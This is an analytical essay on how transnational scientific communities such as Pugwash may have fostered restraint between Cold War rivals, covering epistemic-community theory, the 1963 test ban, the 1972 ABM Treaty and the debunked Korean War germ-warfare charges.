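# Scientific Networks and Restraint Between Rival States, from Pugwash to Artificial Intelligence

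## What an expert community is and how it might restrain rival states

Since the early Cold War, scientists from hostile countries have sometimes tried to agree on which weapons and kinds of research are too dangerous to pursue, and to hold their governments and colleagues to that view. Physicists did so over nuclear weapons and biologists over germ warfare, and some AI researchers in the United States and China are now attempting something similar. Restraint here means choosing not to do, publish or deploy something because of the harm it might cause.

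Rival governments find it hard to agree on restraint because each wants the other to stop but fears being the only one that does, and neither can see much of what happens in the other's laboratories. Their scientists often have more reason to trust one another. They read many of the same journals, use the same methods, and can judge foreign colleagues' competence from their work and, after years of acquaintance, perhaps their honesty. It is unclear whether this personal and professional trust can reduce the distrust between states.

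Political scientists usually study this question using the idea of an epistemic community, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". Many such communities are transnational, meaning they cross borders through people or organizations that do not act as governments.

### What makes a group of experts a community

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave the standard definition in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common. They hold the same values, which give them a reason to act. They agree on what causes the problem and on which measures would lead to which results. They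 accept the same tests of sound knowledge. They also pursue a common policy aim, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

A case from medicine illustrates the four criteria. In the 1970s, hospitals in rich countries began buying computed tomography scanners, expensive machines that spread through clinical practice with little control. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová 2018) describes how health economists, public health specialists, statisticians and some clinicians began meeting to work out what such technologies were worth, and later founded journals and international societies. They came to share a value (public budgets should pay only for treatments that are effective, or cost-effective), a causal belief (decisions based on evidence distribute health care resources better) and a standard of validity (experts can assess and compare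 the benefits and costs of treatments). Their policy aim was for governments to adopt this kind of evaluation, known as health technology assessment.

Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community. They have common training and, up to a point, common methods, but no common policy aim. Haas argues that a subgroup such as the Keynesians may qualify, because its members contribute systematically to a concrete set of projects that follow from their views. Campaigners for a free Tibet do not qualify, according to Cross (2013) in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, because they have a clear aim but are driven by moral conviction rather than professional expertise, though they may take advice from human rights lawyers who have that expertise. Haas's practical test for telling experts from campaigners is how they would respond if new findings undermined their beliefs about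 causes. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on.

Sharing a profession does not by itself make scientists from rival states an expert community. Physicists from two hostile countries may admire each other's work and agree on the physics of a warhead, yet disagree about whether their own countries need one. Haas warns that a common faith in the scientific method does not guarantee solidarity among scientists or make them immune to pressure from the institutions that employ them.

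### How experts' views might become policy

According to Haas, governments turn to specialists when they are uncertain about a problem because it is new or technically complex, often only after a crisis has shown that their usual procedures do not work. The specialists explain causes and effects, such as how certain chemicals damage the ozone layer and what will follow if industry keeps using them. They also frame the danger by explaining what is at stake and who stands to lose, and they can rule out some of the options under discussion as unworkable. Officials may use this advice to work out what their own country's interest is.

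Haas says explicitly that this kind of information does not consist of guesses about other states' intentions. That hardly matters for pollution, but it matters a great deal between military rivals. A government considering whether to give up a weapon wants to know above all whether its rival will do the same, and a shared understanding of blast effects or infection rates cannot settle that.

Next, the account has to reach the other state, usually through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts. It can also spread indirectly, when experts persuade their own officials and those officials persuade their counterparts abroad. The indirect route may be the only one available where secrecy or travel restrictions keep scientists apart, and it allows a community confined to one country to influence another. For example, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces shared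 international ideas about nuclear arms control to a purely American community made up of factions.

Many efforts fail at the point where officials must adopt the experts' ideas. Haas leaves the final choice of policy to decision makers, but he notes that experts can get close to it by joining advisory and regulatory bodies. Löblová compares Poland with the Czech Republic. In Poland, advocates of health technology assessment ran workshops and training for health ministry officials, and some of them then gained influence inside the ministry. They convinced the minister that their method would help with two urgent problems, complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of health services. A similar community in the Czech Republic actively pursued the same goal, but the country had still not institutionalized the method by 2018. Both communities had expertise and worked for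 adoption, but the Polish experts also had allies in the ministry and a minister with problems they could help solve.

Once officials have adopted an idea, institutions can preserve it. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas 1992), the closing article of the same special issue, argues that epistemic communities keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help create. A treaty or a standing commission can keep a practice going after the scientists who proposed it have retired. Haas adds that such cooperation may outlast the distribution of power that first made it possible.

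Experts may not favour cooperation. Haas reports that experts on international commodity agreements increasingly agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempts at coordination collapsed. Experts in different countries may also fail to agree. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, draws on her own studies of growth hormones and of a product that raises milk yields, in which American and European experts interpreted the same evidence differently and governments used their advice to justify different policies. Weapons scientists in two countries could disagree in the same way, or they could sincerely agree that whichever country builds a weapon first will win.

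### Two objections

Cross argues that researchers have applied the concept of an epistemic community too narrowly. In the twenty years after 1992, most of them studied single cases of environmentalists, economists or other scientists, and many readers wrongly came to assume that only scientists and technicians can form such a community. Too many studies also treated these communities as either existing or not. Cross would include other professionals, including diplomats, judges and military officers, and treat a community's strength as a matter of degree. She expects more cohesive communities to have more influence, and she proposes to gauge cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, the professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture.

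Dunlop's review of the literature points to the opposite danger. She found 638 works that cite Haas's article, but very few that identify a community by his four criteria. Most writers use the term loosely, for any group of experts who give policy advice. Both complaints have some merit for the study of rival states. A definition limited to academic scientists would miss the engineers, officers and administrators who could hold back a weapons programme. However, if every friendly meeting of experts counts as a community, the concept explains nothing. It is probably best to keep the four criteria and ask how far a given group meets each of them.

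Cross's evidence for cohesion also warrants caution, because much of it comes from the European Union. She reports that senior military officials often skip a meeting when their governments have given them instructions that clash with the group's consensus, and send deputies to read the instructions out. But these governments are friendly and had already decided to cooperate. A weapons scientist from a rival state who did the same would run far greater risks.

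The more damaging objection is that states listen to experts only when the advice suits them. Dunlop describes cases in which officials picked a community's members to justify a decision they had already made. Cross reports the political scientist Ronald Krebs's view that experts may prevail on seemingly technical questions but seldom shape how leaders understand the basic issues of international relations. In his view, experts may also simply reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. Dunlop cites some survey evidence for this last point, a study of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union which concluded that both political values and national context affected their policy preferences.

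Haas concedes much of this. Leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimate a policy or to spread the blame if it fails. But he replies that experts called in for political reasons may still move policy toward goals the officials had not envisaged, and that under real uncertainty leaders may not know which course is in their own political interest. Cross adds that many experts already work inside government, so it makes little sense to picture them as outsiders waiting for a hearing. Dunlop expects less of experts, arguing that they mostly change how officials understand a problem and that their effect on the eventual decision is usually indirect.

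These replies work best where a government has not made up its mind. A government already convinced that a weapon will give it a decisive advantage lacks the kind of uncertainty that Haas's argument requires. The studies he surveys also found that states were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical matters than in security matters, and that informal links between officials of different countries weakened as an issue gained political importance. Expert restraint may therefore be hardest to achieve on the problems where it would be most valuable.

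### Refusals, norms and treaties

So far "restraint" has covered several different things. An individual scientist can refuse to do a piece of work, or do it and not publish. A whole field can develop a norm, a shared expectation about how its members should behave. States can make an agreement. Success with one is weak evidence of success with the others, because each depends on different people and fails in different ways.

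A scientist can refuse to do the work without anyone's permission or a foreign partner. But the employer can usually give the work to someone else, so a lone refusal may end the scientist's career and delay the project by only a few weeks. Refusal has more effect when the scientist's skill is rare, when many people refuse together, or when the refusal becomes public and changes other people's minds.

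A field enforces its norms through fairly mild sanctions. Editors reject papers, funders withhold grants, and colleagues stop inviting the offender. These sanctions can be surprisingly effective. Haas cites the sociologist Joseph Ben-David, who saw scientific communities as an extreme case of social control with a minimum of informal sanctions. But they work only on people who want to publish and who care what their colleagues think. They have little effect on a researcher in a closed laboratory whose career depends on a ministry. Norms are also hard to write for dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, because the same experiment may be a step toward a vaccine or a weapon.

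An agreement between states formally covers closed laboratories too. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons anywhere. Whether they comply depends on what their governments order and what others can find out.

One kind of restraint may make another easier to achieve. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviewed seven books on activist networks and found that new norms do better when campaigners graft them onto norms that states already accept. Even weak declarations can later become rallying points, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did for Amnesty International. Similarly, diplomats might be able to build a treaty on a norm among biologists. Price warns, though, that nobody can be confident of this pattern without also studying the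 weak norms that languished or faded away.

### Telling influence from coincidence

When two governments give up a weapon some years after their scientists urged them to, the scientists may have persuaded them. But the weapon may also have cost too much, the generals may never have wanted it, or a wider political change may have made it pointless. Knowing the order of events is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

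Haas calls the method for testing whether a network influenced policy "straightforward but painstaking." The researcher first establishes who belonged to the network and what they believed, using early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, memoirs and interviews. The researcher then traces members' contacts with decision makers at particular dates, with the help of delegate lists and the authorship of briefing papers. The claim of influence fails if officials drafted the policy before they met the scientists, but gains strength if the scientists' distinctive ideas appear in official papers soon after a documented meeting. The researcher should also compare countries and periods in which the network was active with those in which it was not.

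The last step is to ask what would have happened otherwise, including which other course was credible at the time and why the government did not take it. Dunlop considers this kind of counterfactual reasoning valuable and underused. It is especially important in studying restraint, because a state may not act for many reasons. A state that gives up a weapon it could not have built, or had no use for, has not restrained itself.

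Competent observers still disagree widely about what ended the Cold War. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista concluded from Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers on both sides that transnational actors at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces, in particular by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. The book was a reply to the widespread belief that scientists and physicians who campaigned across the Iron Curtain had negligible influence, and that the Reagan administration deserves the credit. Scientists could have influenced which response Soviet leaders chose without having created the pressure to respond, so Evangelista's claim is more plausible than the claim that scientists ended the Cold War by themselves, and easier to check against documents.

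Participants' own accounts need more care. *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran 2026) is a firsthand history by three physicists of disarmament efforts they took part in, published partly to encourage other scientists to look for similar openings. Such accounts are very useful for establishing who met whom and when. They are less reliable on what would have happened without the scientists, because participants know their own efforts far better than they know the other pressures on a head of government. The literature as a whole has a related bias. Price sees some merit in the complaint that scholars of transnational activism do not examine failures, and studying only successes cannot show what caused them.

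### Four questions for each case

The definition, the mechanism and the objections lead to four questions that apply equally to physicists, biologists and AI researchers.

1. Did members agree on the danger and the remedy? Alarm is easier to share than a policy. Scientists who all fear a weapon may still disagree over whether to ban it, limit it or build it first, and in that case they lack the common aim that Haas requires.

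2. Did the network reach those who did the dangerous work? International meetings tend to attract eminent academics with permission to travel. The staff of a secret laboratory may never have heard of the norm that such a meeting endorsed, or may think it does not apply to them.

3. Could members refuse, or sway their government? Price points out that the Soviet scientists in Evangelista's study all worked for the state and so were not private citizens in the usual sense. State employment can bring a scientist closer to the people who decide, but it also makes refusal more costly.

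4. Could outsiders check? This is the problem of verification, which means ways for outsiders to confirm that a promise is being kept. Scientists can give a foreign colleague their word in good faith and be mistaken about what their own government is doing, and the colleague's government has no means of telling good faith from a cover story unless it can look for itself.

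## Pugwash and nuclear arms control, 1957 to 1972

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and other threats of war. They began in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. They are probably the best-known attempt by scientists to restrain rival states. The case for their influence rests mainly on the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

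### From a manifesto to a meeting

After Hiroshima, many scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. When the United Nations failed to agree on a plan, some of them concluded that they had to talk to their Soviet colleagues directly, which was impossible while Stalin lived. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, began preparing a joint conference soon after Stalin's death in 1953. By 1955 they had an agenda but had not yet held the conference.

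In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. Rotblat worked out from the fallout that the bomb had a third stage, which greatly increased the contamination, and told the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell drafted a warning about nuclear war and asked eminent scientists to sign it. Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died in April 1955. Russell read out the text, now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, at a crowded press conference in London on 9 July 1955.

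Eleven people signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Russell wanted a balance of left and right, but only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country. The signatories argued that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would be a disaster for every side, so it no longer made sense to ask how one's own side could win. In rather general terms, they called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and on governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

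Russell first planned the meeting for New Delhi in December 1956, but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organizers then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist who had written within days of the manifesto to offer money and a house in Pugwash, his birthplace. Twenty-two participants from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met there in July 1957. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, counts fifteen physicists, two chemists, two physicians, a biologist, a biophysicist and a lawyer.

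Rotblat and his fellow organizers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants broadly agreed on the hazards of nuclear energy, the problems of controlling it and the responsibility of scientists, and they decided to continue meeting. Rotblat attributes this to the trust they already had in one another as scientists, which he thinks carried over to politics. He was not a neutral witness, but both sides kept coming back year after year, which supports his explanation.

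### How the conferences worked

The participants left the organizing to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked American and British scientists what kind of meeting they wanted. Most preferred either small meetings to clarify scientists' own thinking or still smaller ones to influence governments. Very few wanted large gatherings that would issue public resolutions. For some years the committee alternated between the two kinds of small meeting, with occasional exceptions such as an event in Vienna in September 1958, where nearly 10,000 people came to hear Pugwash speakers.

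*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) gives the fullest account of the working rules. The committee decided whom to invite, often on the personal recommendation of earlier participants, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants came as private individuals and spoke for no government. They could use what they heard but could not tell outsiders who had said it. The organizers chose good hotels, set aside small rooms for impromptu talks, and arranged dinners, concerts and walks. Afterwards, participants were supposed to quietly pass useful ideas to their own governments through whatever political contacts they had.

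These rules let a scientist explore a compromise that his government had rejected without a foreign listener later quoting it as an official concession. The committee also discouraged publicity because it wanted access to officials, who would be less likely to listen to people campaigning against them.

Pugwash leaders often said that scientists shared a common language and could put aside national loyalties in discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, although useful ones, since they gave scientists a reason to come and keep coming. In practice, delegates regularly took national positions, especially during Cold War crises.

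Perry Robinson, who took part in Pugwash work for decades, gives a more realistic account of what drew people in. Scientists felt what he calls a "double loyalty", to their country and to their science. A physicist who believed that science should serve humanity could hardly welcome its use for mass destruction, but ignoring the military potential of the atomic nucleus could seem disloyal to the nation. Some scientists put one loyalty first and risked being called enemy dupes or bigoted patriots. Most avoided the problem by treating it as politics, which had no place in the laboratory. A few accepted both loyalties and looked for a way to live with them. Perry Robinson guesses that these few kept Pugwash going, which fits the founders' strategy of seeking influence with their governments rather than a general refusal to work for them.

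### Suspicion and the move to smaller groups

Rotblat and Rabinowitch were political outsiders at home, whereas their Soviet colleagues belonged to the scientific and political elite. The Soviet authorities chose participants they considered reliable, and briefed and debriefed them, but these close ties may also have given the scientists better access to the leadership. The Soviet group at the first fifteen conferences also included Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Academy of Sciences who had served as interpreter in 1957. According to Perry Robinson, participants generally assumed that Pavlichenko was an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and he must have known of this assumption but did nothing to dispel it.

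Many people in the West suspected that Pugwash was a communist front, and a US Senate subcommittee published a critical staff analysis of it in 1961. Soviet hawks also distrusted Pugwash, accusing it of serving Western imperialism (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

The Soviet government did try to use the conferences. In 1960 it was planning a world disarmament congress in Moscow, and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates. Rotblat objected that taking part in a propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. According to Rotblat, Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. If so, Topchiev had found a way to satisfy his government and still protect the conferences, an example of double loyalty. However, the story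 depends on Rotblat's memory, and he published it four decades later.

Eaton became another liability. He was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. In September of that year he told the press that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible*, the report of his remarks finally led the scientists to break with him. The break was expensive. Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) notes that the American group estimated its needs for 1963 at $50,000 and in most years had to manage on about half that.

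Disagreements among participants became public at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Several Americans, including Robert Bowie, Donald Brennan, Amrom Katz and Henry Kissinger, declined to endorse the conference's final statement. Perry Robinson sees this as a possible turning point, after which Pugwash relied less on public statements. Some participants liked such statements, but others thought they came too close to Cold War rhetoric. The refusals also showed that the strategists who were influential in Washington were the least able to sign a text that Soviet delegates would sign too.

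Participants disagreed about what to do about nuclear weapons as well as about wording. Japanese Pugwash scientists wanted to abolish the weapons, while American participants mostly wanted to make the arms race less dangerous and let both sides keep enough weapons to deter an attack. Ruth Adams, who had helped organize the first conference, said in an interview in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* that Pugwash participants were not peaceniks. She said arms control made nuclear weapons more acceptable, because governments could control them, and did not repudiate them. Pugwash as a whole therefore lacked the common policy aim that Haas requires of an epistemic community, though smaller circles within it came closer to having one.

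American officials also wanted smaller talks. State Department papers from 1960 and 1961, which Perry Robinson cites from work by the political scientist Bernd Kubbig, show that officials were impatient with what they saw as a growing faction of propagandists. Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Kennedy, wanted "serious discussions between technicians." In March 1961 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a committee on arms control, which led to a long series of private talks with Soviet scientists. These talks became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Because only two countries took part, participants could return to the same technical problem over several meetings without having to agree on a declaration.

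Evangelista and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the US State Department barred members of one official advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. But Western governments were also starting to find the conferences useful, particularly after the 1960 Moscow conference, and sent scientific and policy advisers to them. Pugwash was becoming a forum for what was later called Track II dialogue, in which private experts from rival countries discuss security, often with their governments' knowledge.

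### Seismic stations and the test ban of 1963

In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) call the test ban treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. American, British and Soviet representatives initialled it in Moscow on 25 July 1963. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes. In the summer of 1958 the three governments sponsored a conference of experts in Geneva, unconnected with Pugwash, which examined ways of detecting explosions, including air sampling and seismic measurement. The conference did not settle how many foreign inspectors a country would have to admit to investigate suspicious tremors.

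According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting twenty. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

Unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", looked like a way around this. Sealed instruments on Soviet territory would automatically record ground vibrations, giving the Americans measurements from close to the source without requiring the Soviet Union to admit resident foreign staff. Supporters of Pugwash say that American and Soviet scientists worked out the proposal together at the tenth conference, in London in September 1962, and that it then passed into the official talks.

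The timing fits, since by early 1963 negotiators were discussing black boxes and the Soviet Union had again agreed to three inspections a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* describes how the United States first demanded ten to twelve inspections, then ten, then seven, so that a settlement seemed possible. The talks then stalled with the two sides only four inspections apart.

But the order of events does not show that officials took the idea from Pugwash, or that it changed what they were willing to accept. Washington was reconsidering its position before the London conference. In the summer of 1962, Time reported, a Pentagon research agency announced new seismic techniques that made it much easier than expected to tell an explosion from an earthquake. President Kennedy called in sixteen officials to consider changing the American programme, and one option was to let each country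 run its own monitoring stations, subject to international inspection. Better seismology, paid for by the American military, could therefore have produced much of the flexibility that supporters attribute to the scientists' meeting.

A larger problem with the claim is that the black boxes were meant to detect underground explosions, and the treaty does not cover underground tests. The agreement the three governments signed was closer to an American proposal of February 1960, rejected by the Soviet Union, that would have begun with a halt to atmospheric tests. Each side could detect atmospheric explosions with its own instruments from outside the other's territory, so they did not need to agree on a number of inspections. The black-box proposal may have kept negotiators talking during a difficult winter, but it did not solve the problem the scientists had designed it for, which was how to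 verify a ban on underground tests.

Karnofsky reports that a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson cites people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited the Pugwash conferences for both the 1963 and the 1972 treaties. Their statements deserve more weight than the organizers' own, since the scientists were trying to influence the negotiators. However, people who praise the conferences afterwards rarely identify which decision would have gone differently without them. Other informal channels were also open. Kraft and Sachse mention the American editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963.

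Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, is cautious about how much researchers can establish, because the meetings were private and the organization's structure was complicated. Kraft and Sachse add that the leaders preferred to handle sensitive business in person or by telephone and were wary of putting it on paper. The confidentiality that attracted participants to the conferences has left historians with a poor record of what they achieved. The conferences may have had influence that was never documented, but the lack of documents is not evidence that they did.

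### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

The claim about missile defence is better supported, because historians can trace more of the steps. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is designed to destroy an incoming nuclear missile. Under the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build no more than two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

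American scientists gave two reasons for limiting a defensive weapon. Both depend on the assumption that each side deters the other by being able to strike back after an attack.

The first concerns the arms race. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival builds a defence that can stop half of them. The cheapest way for the first country to restore its original threat may be to build another 1,000, after which both countries have spent a great deal and neither is safer. The first country also has to guess how well the defence will work, so it will probably build more than it needs.

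The second reason is that, in a crisis, missile defences can encourage a first strike. A country that strikes first can destroy many of its enemy's missiles on the ground, and even a mediocre defence might partly stop the weakened and disorganized reply. If both countries have defences, each has more reason to fear that the other will strike first, and therefore more reason to do so itself.

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines the evidence for each step in the case for Pugwash. The argument is that American scientists influenced their Soviet colleagues, those colleagues influenced the Soviet leadership, and the leadership's changed views led to the treaty. Most of her evidence comes from Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, so her study is more a check on his reasoning than an independent search of the archives.

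The idea came from the United States, not from the conferences, and the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. Adler, who traces the spread of this and other American ideas, describes Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people established and maintained connections. In his account the scientists matter a great deal, but mostly as advisers to their own government. Pugwash contributed by passing the idea on, and Rani likewise finds no evidence that it produced new policy ideas in this case.

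There is good evidence that Americans persuaded some Soviet scientists. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts that in 1964 US scientists told Soviet colleagues that ABM systems would fail against a determined opponent and would stimulate an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit them. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January of that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after further informal meetings said that he had become more sympathetic by later in the year. The argument against ABM systems was probably unfamiliar to him, since Soviet military planning still emphasized striking first if an American attack seemed imminent.

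Rani thinks the conferences were probably necessary for this change of mind. Soviet scientists could read American arguments in journals, but those articles were about what was good for the United States. In person, an American colleague could explain why limits would also serve Soviet interests, answer objections and return to the subject at the next meeting. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash also came to oppose ABMs, but Evangelista regards them as unusually independent thinkers.

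How the scientists' arguments reached the Soviet leadership is only partly documented. Soviet participants had personal and institutional ties to the leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and other senior figures. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABMs while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December. Evangelista suggests that a KGB agent in the delegation could have reported on the discussions directly to the leadership. If so, the surveillance that Western participants resented would have helped to spread their arguments.

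Soviet leaders could therefore have heard the scientists' case, but there is very little direct evidence that scientists appealed to them personally. Von Hippel credits two senior scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. Evangelista found an especially useful 1972 report by Millionshchikov on fifteen years of Pugwash in a Moscow archive. But Millionshchikov headed the Soviet group and wrote the report to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to present the group's work as valuable.

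The last step, that exposure to these arguments shaped the leaders' decision, is an inference. Soviet officials began to justify limits on ABMs in terms of strategic stability, and Evangelista takes this as a sign that the scientists' arguments had reached them. But the officials may have adopted the other side's vocabulary as a tactic to help reach an agreement. Soviet leaders could also have learned the same arguments from American officials, who made them before and during the arms talks.

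State interest offers a simpler explanation. Brezhnev and his prime minister wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. Soviet ABM projects had gone badly, and the two men may have concluded that an effective defence was out of reach, in which case they gave up very little. The ABM Treaty also appealed to Americans for reasons other than stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters managed to serve three purposes at once: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. Officials who wanted an advantage could therefore support the treaty without accepting the scientists' theory.

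Evangelista replies that none of these other motives was decisive, because some Soviet officials were still optimistic about the technology. A government that expected a working defence would not have given it up merely to improve diplomatic relations. Rani considers the two accounts about equally likely. She still calls the treaty a "big win" for this kind of diplomacy, and one reader objected that even odds hardly support the label. She agreed with another reader that Pugwash was not strictly necessary for the treaty, since the Soviet side might have accepted an American proposal during bargaining. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that the scientists gave Soviet leaders an additional, respectable reason for a policy they already had some cause to want.

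Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers during the Cold War, and finds that the sources show both the conferences' importance as a forum and their limits. This view is easier to defend than the claim that the conferences produced the treaty. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to discuss nuclear strategy. Without the contacts they made at Pugwash, there would probably have been no bilateral study group, and the conversations of 1964 would have been much harder to arrange.

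It is also uncertain how much restraint the treaty produced. Rani doubts that either country would have built a large missile defence in the years just after 1972 without it, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly. The main benefit may have been political, because the agreement improved relations and made later negotiations easier.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty covered activities that each government could monitor for itself, so neither had to rely on the scientists' word that the other would comply. Personal trust helped the scientists exchange arguments, but governments could check compliance without it. Satellites could photograph the large radars and launchers that ABM sites needed, and instruments outside a country could detect a nuclear explosion in its atmosphere.

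## The Pugwash study groups and the ban on biological weapons

Governments could not monitor biological weapons from a distance the way they could monitor missile sites and nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for a weapon may look just like one that makes vaccines from the outside. When Pugwash took up the subject in 1959, the main treaty was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets countries make and keep them. The United States had not joined. In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans possession as well. Scientists connected with Pugwash worked on the problem for most of the time between those two dates.

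### Germ-warfare charges in Korea

In May 1951, during the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of spreading smallpox. In February 1952 North Korea and China began a much larger campaign, alleging that American aircraft were dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, claimed that 448 aircraft had done so over north-east China in less than a week.

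The International Committee of the Red Cross offered to send a small team of Swiss, Indian and Pakistani investigators. Leitenberg (2019) recounts in *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* that neither accuser replied directly. The Soviet Union then vetoed an American proposal in the UN Security Council for a Red Cross inquiry. In April 1953 the General Assembly voted 51 to 5 to set up its own commission, but it never started work because China and North Korea would not cooperate.

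The accusers preferred a commission of scientists convened by the World Peace Council, a body under Soviet control. The commission's chairman, Joseph Needham, was a well-known British scientist and a Marxist. He had headed a British scientific mission in wartime China and helped investigate Japan's use of biological weapons there. The commission spent about two months in China and North Korea in the summer of 1952 and published a 669-page report endorsing the charges. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) identifies the only bacteriologist among the commission's ten members as Nikolay Zhukov-Verezhnikov, a Soviet microbiologist and KGB general.

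The commission did no field investigation and relied on samples and testimony that a Chinese government body had collected. When asked what proof he had that certain plague bacteria came from a suspicious swarm of voles, Needham reportedly replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." He admitted that the affair could have been a patriotic conspiracy, but he preferred to believe that the Chinese were not pretending. Trust between scientists of different countries had helped to spread a false accusation of a war crime. The founders of Pugwash later hoped that such trust would reduce the danger of war.

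The evidence that the charges were false is now very strong. In 1998 researchers obtained a dozen documents from Soviet archives that describe how Soviet advisers and North Korean personnel prepared fake infection sites before the commission arrived. In May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet government told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious". Wu Zhili, who had directed the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea, called the episode a "false alarm" in a memoir published in 2013, after his death. His laboratory had found no disease-causing bacteria on the insects that soldiers collected, and he had found no suspicious cases of sudden death or illness.

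China and North Korea still maintain the charges, and some Western writers agree with them. The Truthout opinion article *Suppressing US War Crimes* cites the confessions of captured American airmen, which the airmen withdrew after they got home. It also objects that the Soviet documents are only hand-made copies, but Leitenberg reports that three former Soviet officials confirmed the documents were authentic. Wu's account from the Chinese side also supports them.

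Western governments denied the charges but never organized a serious scientific reply. Individual scientists in Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote critical assessments. Leitenberg thinks an international panel could have done much more even without access to North Korea, for example by compiling old disease records and sampling insects in South Korea. He suggests that an independent coalition of scientists could have done this work, but none existed.

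### The 1959 conference

According to Perry Robinson, Pugwash first took up the subject because there was no international means of investigating such charges. Brock Chisholm, a Canadian who took part in the first Pugwash conference, had headed the World Health Organization (WHO) during most of the Korean War. He had told his staff to prepare for an investigating team, but the WHO never sent one. Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the WHO, helped plan a special Pugwash conference on chemical and biological warfare and then led Pugwash's work on the subject for about forty years.

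Twenty-six people attended the conference in the village of Pugwash in August 1959. Perry Robinson describes it as the first international meeting since the start of the Cold War at which knowledgeable scientists from East and West discussed chemical and biological weapons. In a welcoming message, Bertrand Russell drew attention to a publicity campaign by the US Army Chemical Corps to persuade Congress and the press that these weapons were effective and humane.

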